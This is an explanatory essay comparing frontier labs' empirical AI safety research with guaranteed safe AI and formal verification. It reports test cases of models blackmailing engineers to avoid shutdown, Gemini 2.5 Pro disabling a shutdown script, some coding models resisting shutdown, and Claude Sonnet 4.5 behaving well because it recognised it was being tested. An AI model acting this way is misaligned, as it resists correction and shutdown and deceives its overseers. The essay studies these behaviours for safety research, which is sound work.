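# Empirical research culture at frontier AI labs and the case against provable safety

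## What are empirical AI safety and guaranteed safe AI?

Empirical AI safety and guaranteed safe AI are two approaches to keeping very capable AI systems from doing serious harm. Empirical researchers study existing systems. They look for dangerous behaviour, try to remove it, and measure whether the attempt worked. Researchers in guaranteed safe AI want a machine-checkable mathematical argument that a system's behaviour stays within stated limits. Safety teams at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), mostly take the empirical approach.

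### How a lab finds and corrects a bad behaviour

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer sets by hand. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents (pretraining). They then train it on example conversations and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, and developers use those judgements to build a scoring model, then train the network to score well on it. Before release, testers run evaluations (set tasks or scenarios with a score) and red-team the model (deliberately try to provoke harmful output).

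One case from Anthropic shows how testing feeds back into training. In 2025 the company published experiments in which models from many developers, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes took plainly harmful actions. The best-known result was that models blackmailed engineers to prevent their own shutdown; Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a remedy. The researchers first asked whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. They came to think instead that the model was falling back on habits from pretraining, because nearly all its safety training had been ordinary chat and had not prepared it to use software tools and act on its own.

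The team then wrote thousands of scenarios resembling the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the model resisted the temptation. The average rate of bad behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%, a smaller drop than the team had hoped for. When the training answers also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a third dataset achieved the same rate with far less text, even though in those conversations a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

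The last result matters because training on material close to a test can lower the score on that test without fixing the underlying fault, and developers can then no longer rely on the test to detect it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic could see this because it had other tests for comparison. In *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

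The empiricist approach is the view that researchers must find and check safety methods by repeated experiment on real models. It often accompanies a second idea, prosaic alignment, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would follow if developers reached human-level AI using roughly the learning methods they already had, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to make AI safe on that assumption. It specifies the kind of AI to be made safe but not how researchers should study it. Christiano thought that having such an AI available might let researchers work several times faster, but would not supply the missing ideas.

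### What it means to prove a controller safe

Formal verification uses machine-checkable logic to prove that a design or program meets a stated specification. Engineers practised it long before anyone proposed it for general AI. A very small machine is enough to show how it works.

A gate has two motors on one shaft. Motor A turns the shaft one way to open the gate, motor B turns it the other way to close it, and running both at once would wreck the machinery. A controller reads two buttons many times a second. It runs A if someone is pressing Open and B is off, and it runs B if someone is pressing Close and A is off; otherwise it stops the motor. A technician who tries the buttons one at a time, in any order and for any length of time, will never see both motors run at once. But if two people press both buttons at the same instant while the gate is at rest, both motors are off, so the controller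 starts both.

A verifier checks each of the controller's acceptable states. There are three (both motors off, only A running, only B running), and each allows four combinations of button presses, which makes twelve cases. Eleven lead to another acceptable state, and the twelfth leads to both motors running. To fix this, engineers add a condition to each motor, so that A runs only if nobody is pressing Close and B runs only if nobody is pressing Open. Both motors could then start together only if Open were both pressed and not pressed, which is a contradiction. Since the controller begins with both motors off, and no step leads from an acceptable state to the forbidden one, the motors never run together, no matter how many steps the controller takes. Engineers write this property as G ¬(A ∧ B), read as "always, not both A and B".

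Real controllers have more states than anyone could check by hand, so engineers use a program called a model checker to search them. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* includes a case from the Finnish nuclear industry that Pakonen and colleagues published in 2017. The requirement, which had the same form as the one for the gate, was that a control system must never have two modes set at the same time. The design had 57 blocks and about 550 million reachable states, and it did not meet the requirement.

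None of this applies to the physical hardware. If a relay welds shut and motor A keeps turning after the controller has switched it off, both motors can run together even though the theorem about the controller is still true.

### World model, specification, verifier

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) extends this scheme from small controllers to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. The paper has seventeen authors, including the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. David Dalrymple works at ARIA, a British government research agency, and most of the others work at universities. One lists the AI company xAI as his employer, and none lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

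"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe (GS) AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not bring about. Ideally, according to the paper, society would set the tolerable level of risk by collective deliberation. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to.

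One of their examples is DNA synthesis, and it is easy to follow a single output through it. Suppose that an AI system proposes a DNA sequence for a new enzyme and a laboratory wants to order it. The world model takes the sequence and returns what it might lead to: which proteins it could produce, and what they could do in a human body. Suppose the specification requires the chance of a harmful use to be below one in a million. The science is unsettled, so the world model keeps three rival accounts of how the protein behaves. The verifier works out an upper limit on the risk under each and gets one in fifty million, one in two million, and one in 250,000. The third figure is over the limit, so the order does not go through, although the other two accounts would have allowed it. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

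The verifier is meant to err towards refusal. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that the world model should, where feasible, be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it may include outcomes that can't happen but never omits one that can. The verifier will therefore reject some harmless sequences. Critics press hardest on whether anyone can build such a model for human bodies, let alone for human societies.

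The verifier in this example did not inspect the AI system's internals. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI, which may stay entirely opaque so long as the verifier can approve what it does. A large language model built by today's methods could therefore be part of a GS AI system. On this version of the proposal, prosaic AI is compatible with mathematical guarantees, and someone can accept Christiano's assumption about how the AI is built without accepting the empiricist view of how to make it safe.

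### Degrees of assurance

GS AI allows for assurances weaker than complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
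| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier's scale is the most informative because it includes the labs' current practice. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a standard set of tests is level 2, and automated red-teaming is level 4. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* holds that strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a formula shows how much of the system's possible behaviour the search for failures has covered so far. At level 9, the verifier produces an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. An ordinary formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero.

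They also want work to continue across the whole range, including evaluations that need few resources, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. But they deny that the lower levels will be enough for systems capable of catastrophe. They accept that GS AI may not be the only way to get guarantees, and suggest that researchers might instead extract an understandable policy from a trained network and prove things about that policy directly.

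An older and narrower proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), makes no such allowance and argues that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across all domains. Both men later co-wrote the 2024 paper, which counts their proposal as one form of guaranteed safe AI. The proposal centres on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Special hardware would run only such code, so a DNA synthesiser or a drone would check for a valid proof before acting. Neural networks would help to discover algorithms and find proofs, but the powerful systems that people deploy would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro considered far too messy to verify.

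In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave a toy example of the approach they had in mind. He and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then converted what the network had learned into an ordinary program, and they used a formal verification language to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. This is an easy case because everyone already knows what correct addition is.

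Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This shows that a safe system has a proof of its safety, but the proof might be too long for anyone to find. If replacing neural networks with verified code is hopeless, that counts against Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal but leaves most of the 2024 framework intact.

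### What a test covers and what a proof covers

Testing gives information about the cases someone tried, while a proof covers every case in a mathematical model but gives no assurance about anything the model leaves out.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he knew the exception, which is that trying every possible input amounts to a proof when there are few enough of them. This works for the gate controller, which has twelve cases, but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10<sup>50</sup> different prompts that are only ten pieces long.

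Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that one working attack proves a program can be broken, but no finite list of failed attacks proves it is safe, because safety is a claim about every input. They also prove that, over programs in general, an automated search that gives up after a set number of attempts will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe ones, however well machine learning guides it. A particular program may still have a proof of safety, as the repaired gate controller does.

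Tests can still support numerical estimates of failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, it probably fails less than once per million miles. The test gives only modest support for this conclusion, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of completing it without failing. The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to driverless cars.

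Proofs have a comparable weakness, and the same authors give a formula for it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a thousand steps. Over a hundred thousand steps it falls below one in ten thousand, which makes the guarantee worthless even though the proof has no flaw.

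So each method has gaps, as people on both sides have said in print. The two sides also share much of the fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Dalrymple and colleagues count Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the experts who have warned that advanced AI may threaten human survival, and they use Anthropic's AI Safety Levels to say when stronger guarantees become critical. Anthropic calls the full alignment of highly intelligent models an unsolved problem. Why, then, did researchers who share this worry choose experiment over proof?

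## Why do frontier labs insist on studying safety in current models?

The labs' preference for experiment is fairly recent. In the 2000s and early 2010s the best-known organisation working on the safety of advanced AI was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and its work was almost entirely theoretical. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. In MIRI's 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein compared AI safety to chess. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, decades before a machine beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein likewise wanted to work out how to build a safe system with unlimited computing power before dealing with the practical limits.

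In 2016, Christiano argued for working on prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with known learning methods. He reasoned that nobody could describe a fundamentally new kind of AI in enough detail to study it, whereas the known methods gave researchers something definite to work on. He also argued that if those methods led to human-level AI, there might be little warning.

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, described the resulting split in a series of blog posts called "More Is Different for AI". People with the engineering view start from the faults of existing systems and ask which will get worse. People with the philosophy view start from hypothetical, very advanced systems and rely on thought experiments. Steinhardt thought machine-learning researchers underrated the philosophy view, because larger models keep acquiring abilities that smaller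 ones lack. He also thought people with the philosophy view underrated experiments, because the results often carry over to new systems better than one would expect.

### The danger of reasoning from the armchair

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the labs' argument most directly. It starts from the claim that scientists rarely make fast progress unless they can keep checking their ideas against what they study. In AI safety, that means checking them against the behaviour of trained models, which Anthropic calls its main source of "ground truth". Without that check, researchers may focus on problems that never arise or miss large ones that do.

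Anthropic supports this with two examples in a footnote. Training changes a network's numbers in small steps that reduce its error. Researchers had long and widely assumed, on theoretical grounds, that networks might get stuck in local minima, where every small step increases the error even though a larger change could reduce it. This turned out to matter much less than they had feared. Adversarial examples, however, surprised researchers. These are inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that cause a network to make gross mistakes, such as misreading a photograph that looks unaltered to a person.

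Two examples can't show how often armchair reasoning fails, and neither involves an AI system acting on its own. Adversarial examples also count against experimenters, who measured the accuracy of image classifiers for years before anyone looked for such inputs. Theory has had successes too, such as showing researchers what to test. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Google DeepMind's safety researchers now propose tests that tempt a model with opportunities to do both. Models in Anthropic's blackmail tests did resist shutdown, but researchers needed experiments to learn why, and the cause appears to be habits from pretraining rather than the goal-directed reasoning Omohundro had in mind.

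Anthropic concludes only that empirically grounded research will have the most relevance and impact. It still sees a place for theoretical and conceptual research, which it expects good experiments to improve. It treats its own plans as short-term bets and says it can't guarantee that its current line of research will succeed.

### Why small models won't do

An empiricist could work entirely on small, cheap models, as Anthropic acknowledges. It gives four reasons for thinking that this would not be enough:

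- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and may be intractable without access to such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers for a judge.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
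- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic expects to be obtainable only from large models.

The first reason was largely a prediction in 2023. The second is the strongest, because nobody can test a method on a model too weak to carry it out. The third is a reason to study models of a range of sizes, including small ones. Anthropic's own plans also show that some of the most relevant work doesn't need frontier models. To study deception, it proposed deliberately training models too small to do harm to be deceptive, and said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

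Anthropic adds that access through an ordinary paid interface is not enough, because interpretability research (working out what a network computes internally) and retraining require the model itself. That is a good argument for giving safety researchers full access to frontier models, but it doesn't show that they must work for the company that trains those models.

### Will this year's lessons hold next year?

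Safety experiments on current models are useful for future models only if the two are sufficiently alike. *Core views on AI safety* leaves this premise mostly implicit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) lists it as one of five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's work. The paper calls it "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow without large, sudden jumps as computing power, data and research effort increase.

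They need to assume that AI capabilities grow smoothly because they accept that ordinary trial and error is unsafe for the gravest risks. For most technologies, they write, developers can release a product in stages, watch for harm and then fix it, but this is unacceptable when the harm could be on the scale of humanity. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. If AI capabilities grow smoothly, however, developers can find faults in a weaker system before they build a dangerous one. Safety methods then need to work only for the next few increases in scale, not for arbitrarily powerful AI.

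As evidence, Shah and colleagues note that large jumps are historically rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, partly because solving one subproblem leaves others as bottlenecks. Average scores over broad sets of AI tasks are also fairly predictable. In one study they cite, forecasts of these averages after a tenfold increase in computing power were off by at most 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks are more erratic, but Shah and colleagues found only a few published cases where a model went straight from guessing to above 90%. The two they describe involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more.

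Some apparent jumps also come from how researchers measure performance. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90%, its score for whole answers rises to 59%, so gradual improvement in the underlying skill looks like a sudden jump. Shah and colleagues give this explanation little weight, because in practice people usually need the whole answer, and researchers may pick the smoother measure only with hindsight.

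The assumption of approximate continuity covers progress relative to inputs, not progress per month. If AI systems take over AI research, inputs could surge and capabilities could leap quickly without violating the assumption. There might then be little time to run an experiment, understand the result and act on it. DeepMind's answer is to have AI systems speed up safety research as well. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi strongly agreed with three of the other assumptions but called this one "scary as all hell".

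Anthropic and DeepMind give reasons that nearly contradict each other. Anthropic studies large models mainly because they differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly and unpredictably, while DeepMind relies on change being gradual. If change is too abrupt, researchers can learn little about next year's frontier model from this year's, but if it is smooth enough, they might be able to study a small model instead. The labs' case for experiments at the frontier therefore requires a rate of change somewhere in between. An Anthropic researcher took roughly that position in an online discussion of the company's essay, saying that even abrupt changes usually occur over a tenfold range of computing power. He did not claim to know this with confidence, and he thought abrupt changes in safety properties were "very possible".

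Safety properties are harder to predict than capabilities. All of DeepMind's evidence for continuity concerns what models can do, but the labs need to predict what models will do. Smooth benchmark curves don't rule out an abrupt change in behaviour. A model might improve gradually at planning and at recognising tests, then suddenly behave differently once it is good enough at both to work out that behaving well under observation is to its advantage. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, warning that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

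### Learning from release

OpenAI extends the argument from lab experiments to product releases. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company had posted by early March 2025, explains that OpenAI used to imagine artificial general intelligence arriving in a single moment, and so treated early systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant. In 2019, for example, it initially withheld the language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases models step by step, watches how people use and misuse them, and improves the safeguards.

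DeepMind agrees that releasing a model reveals things that testers miss, since its many users may find an ability the developer overlooked. But a product launch carries different risks from a lab experiment, so an argument for one doesn't automatically justify the other. Shah and colleagues describe how a release could go wrong even if capabilities grow smoothly with scale. Someone outside the lab might discover a new way of prompting the model that makes it much more capable, and users would then have access to capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

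Fortune (2025) reported a sharper objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. He accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that its post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof. Someone can believe that releasing models teaches useful lessons and still think the developer should first have to show that the release is safe.

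OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a newer example. During limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode supports the prediction that new capabilities bring new faults, and that people sometimes find them only by using the model. But only employees used this model, so the episode is better evidence for a cautious internal trial than for public release.

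### More now depends on the experiments

Between 2023 and 2026, the labs kept studying safety in current models as the risks grew. In 2023, Anthropic did not think existing systems posed an imminent concern. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it described its most powerful models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want chemical or biological weapons. It also thought that AI might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

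The roadmap sets dated targets, whereas the 2023 essay described research directions. Anthropic aimed to have a systematic programme of "alignment assessments" by October 2026, which would combine behavioural tests with interpretability findings and check the methods on intentionally misaligned models. The roadmap also includes provable inference, but as a security project rather than a way to prove that Claude behaves well.

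Anthropic already uses such assessments, together with monitoring, to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is very low, though not negligible. Experiments must provide stronger evidence for this claim than for the 2023 argument, because a test that helps researchers decide what to study next may still be weak evidence that a model is safe to use.

### Three claims that people run together

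People arguing about the empiricist approach often mix up three claims: that experiments are useful, that useful experiments need frontier models, and that safety work without experiments is premature. Almost everyone, including Dalrymple and colleagues, accepts the first. The second is more contentious, but it is an argument against small-scale experiments, not against proofs. A developer could accept both and still fund a verifier, so only the third claim counts against research programmes that seek safety guarantees.

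Safety researchers can study frontier models only if somebody builds them, and Anthropic called the decision to do so a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid hastening the arrival of dangerous technology, but feared that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It showed some restraint with the first version of Claude, which it used for safety research in 2022 and started to deploy only when the model's lead over publicly available systems had narrowed.

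When Anthropic shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, several readers thought that the argument proved too much. One accepted, for the sake of argument, that progress on safety needs feedback from real models, but drew the opposite conclusion about scaling. If nobody can explain why GPT-4 has abilities that GPT-3 lacked, this reader argued, developers should stop building larger models and study that difference until they can predict the next one. On this view, there is little reason to expect a company that can't understand and control its current models to manage with stronger ones. The objection is still an empiricist's, since the proposal is to run more experiments on existing models before anyone builds the next. Another reader, looking back in 2026, thought that the opportunity had largely passed, since the next new abilities would probably be too hard to define for such a study.

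The first critic also complained that Anthropic could justify scaling however hard safety turned out to be. If safety is easy, the critic argued, larger models do little harm. If it is difficult but achievable, researchers need those models to study. If it is nearly impossible, researchers can use them as evidence for raising the alarm. The critic was responding to an Anthropic researcher, who had told another reader that the company had no official probabilities, but that its staff's views averaged out to a roughly even spread across the possibilities. The researcher had also called a one-in-three chance of the worst case "absolutely terrifying" and written that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence that things were better than that. This is a strong condition, but he stated it in a forum comment, which did not bind the company.

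Another commenter pointed to a problem that arises even if every developer is sincere. If several organisations each estimate whether building a more powerful model is worth the risk, their estimates will differ, and the one that errs furthest towards optimism will be the most willing to go ahead. The more organisations there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be far too optimistic.

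The labs' best defence is that others will build such systems anyway. Shah and colleagues argue that if one careless developer races ahead, restraint by the rest may achieve little. That may well be true, but it is an argument about competition, and the philosophy of experiment does not support it. The labs also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Anthropic concedes that its work on AI development may bias its expectation of rapid progress.

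### Have the labs called proof premature?

In these statements, none of the three labs claims that safety work without experiments is premature as a general rule. Anthropic says that theory has a place, and in 2023 it hoped that interpretability might one day provide "strong guarantees of safety". OpenAI says that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory. It also says that formal verification has been impractical for people to carry out at scale, but that future AI might make it possible. This is a reason to wait, but the obstacle is the labour required rather than a lack of experimental evidence.

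Shah and colleagues at DeepMind would ideally like theoretical guarantees, but think that the science of deep learning can't yet supply them. They also doubt that any mathematical theory could cover a system in open-ended use. They favour research areas that already have empirical support or that seem necessary for reducing risk. They leave out agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI pursued, because they aren't yet confident that it will add value. But they list applying formal methods to AI among the longer-term bets worth funding, and cite Dalrymple and colleagues when they discuss proofs as a possible basis for future safety cases. They think that developers can currently verify only small neural networks, but might eventually verify parts of larger systems.

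DeepMind's other reason is timing. Its researchers find it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want measures that a developer could quickly apply to models trained in the current way. Approaches with stronger guarantees might not be ready by then. This is a reasonable way to set a company's priorities, and it largely explains why a lab might do little work on guarantees without rejecting them. But if guarantees will take ten years and might prove necessary, that is a reason for someone to start now, even if it isn't the frontier labs.

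Research on provable safety can also use experiments. Tegmark's verified program for adding binary numbers began as a trained neural network. A lab could build a verifier for one narrow job, such as screening DNA orders, and measure how many harmless orders it rejects and how many dangerous ones an expert can get past it.

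## How do fast feedback and legible results decide which safety work gets done?

The frontier labs leave room for work on guarantees in their public statements, but they do little of it themselves. Such work may lose out even if nobody rejects it, because labs choose among projects repeatedly, and a project that produces a usable result within weeks has an advantage each time.

### How the selection works

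Suppose two researchers at a lab each ask for a year of staff time. One wants to stop a model from flattering its users. She already has a test that scores flattery, and after three weeks of retraining a small model she has cut the rate from, say, 40% to 25%. Her colleagues can rerun the test and compare her method with others. She can publish the result, give her data to the team training the next model, and show a manager what the project has achieved. All of this makes her next request easier to grant.

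The other researcher wants a safety guarantee for an AI system that runs a chemistry laboratory. After a year he has built part of a world model. The work may be excellent, but a verifier can't approve anything without a finished world model and a specification, so he doesn't have even a weak guarantee to show. His manager has to take the value of the work on trust.

A result is legible if a colleague who does not share the theory behind it can check it. Someone who thinks the researcher's account of flattery is nonsense can still check the flattery score. The unfinished world model makes sense mainly to people who already believe in the programme. A verifier built only to screen DNA orders would be far more legible than that model.

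This is a hypothesis about how labs work. The direct evidence would be the proposals they reject, which they don't publish, but two published projects show parts of the process.

### Ten failures that already had a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do safety research on their own. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They said they chose these problems partly because public benchmarks already existed, so a test could show whether a fix worked without anyone having to judge the research.

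They picked ten failures:

- sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief)
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training
- following instructions hidden in a document or web page
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants)
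- concealing uncertainty

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then posted what it had learned to a shared forum and started again. The rules forbade agents to use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

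The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the training closed. If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90%, it has closed three quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives about 43%, where an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero.

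Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise, so they would have been wrong to rely on a single convenient measure.

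The comparison with people needs more care. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20%.

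However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' reported result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The 20% is also an average over six people's proposals. Against the best human proposal on deception, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage at only 20%. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities, so the human ideas were easy to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

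Even on that modest reading, the study shows how a measurable target attracts further work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A lab can now pay for hundreds of attempts at a problem if the results can be scored. It can also try the results on its own products. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model reached 65% on an audit of the ten failures, and the released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

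Problems without a score get none of this help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for it. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of independent work, and worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability. The study appears on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title, which specifies "well-characterized" failures, fits the evidence better.

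Formal proof should benefit from the same kind of automation, since a proof checker can immediately show whether a proof is valid. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) list proving a mathematical result among "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success. They contrast these with "fuzzy" tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. In guaranteed safe AI, the fuzzy tasks are deciding whether the world model leaves something out and whether the specification captures what people want. Fast feedback therefore favours proofs about well-defined programs but does little to improve the world model or the specification.

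### A DeepMind team changes course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains why the team gave up that goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a proxy task, a test on today's models that would show whether the work is making progress. When a project starts from curiosity instead, the team aims to find out within two weeks whether it is working, and drops it if there is no sign of that.

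The team's main example of wasted effort was its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers hoped that each feature would match something a person could recognise. The team measured progress by how much of the model's performance remained after this rewriting when only a given number of features could be active. The results improved, but nobody could say what an improvement meant or how much was needed.

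The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors, but they mostly did not. The features did help researchers notice unexpected things inside a model, such as whether it recognised a person's name. The team decided this benefit was too small to justify the field's level of investment.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a similar example. The model scored 0% for misbehaviour on a set of existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern in the network's activity that tracked this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and this simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders.

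Sometimes the team could explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that its instructions conflicted. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. That answered the question about Gemini, but another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.

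The clearest sign of selection is in a footnote about models that might one day reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Nanda and colleagues call detecting deception in such reasoning an extremely important problem, but they think too little is known about those models for anyone to study it productively now. They usually advise waiting when good proxy tasks are lacking. This is a sensible way to use a small team, but it postpones work on an important problem because nobody can measure it yet.

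A few days later Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, disagreed and defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people understand why it works. He also denied that ambitious research lacks feedback. His group trains networks with unusually few connections, and it could explain a simple behaviour with about half a dozen components. A 2022 study of a roughly similar behaviour had needed more than two dozen much larger ones.

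### Measurable or important?

This kind of selection may reward what researchers can measure over what matters. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why safety research is especially exposed to this problem. Researchers can usually measure improvements in a model's abilities directly, but they can't test whether they have prevented catastrophic behaviour by putting the model where it could cause a catastrophe. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much they can infer about the real danger from a good score on the substitute, and they have no benchmark for checking that judgement.

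*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* makes a further argument, using "legible" for problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand. If leaders are unlikely to release a model while a legible problem remains open, solving that problem may lead them to release the model sooner, with the problems they don't understand still in it. On this view, some measurable safety work could do harm. The argument assumes that leaders really do hold back when they see an open problem, and that the other problems are serious.

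One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to asking researchers for a route to impact in advance, arguing that neither Newton nor Darwin could have given one. Nanda's team concedes that short deadlines may cause the field to miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to support. But they reply that researchers are drawn to intellectually satisfying work and tend to stay with it too long. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

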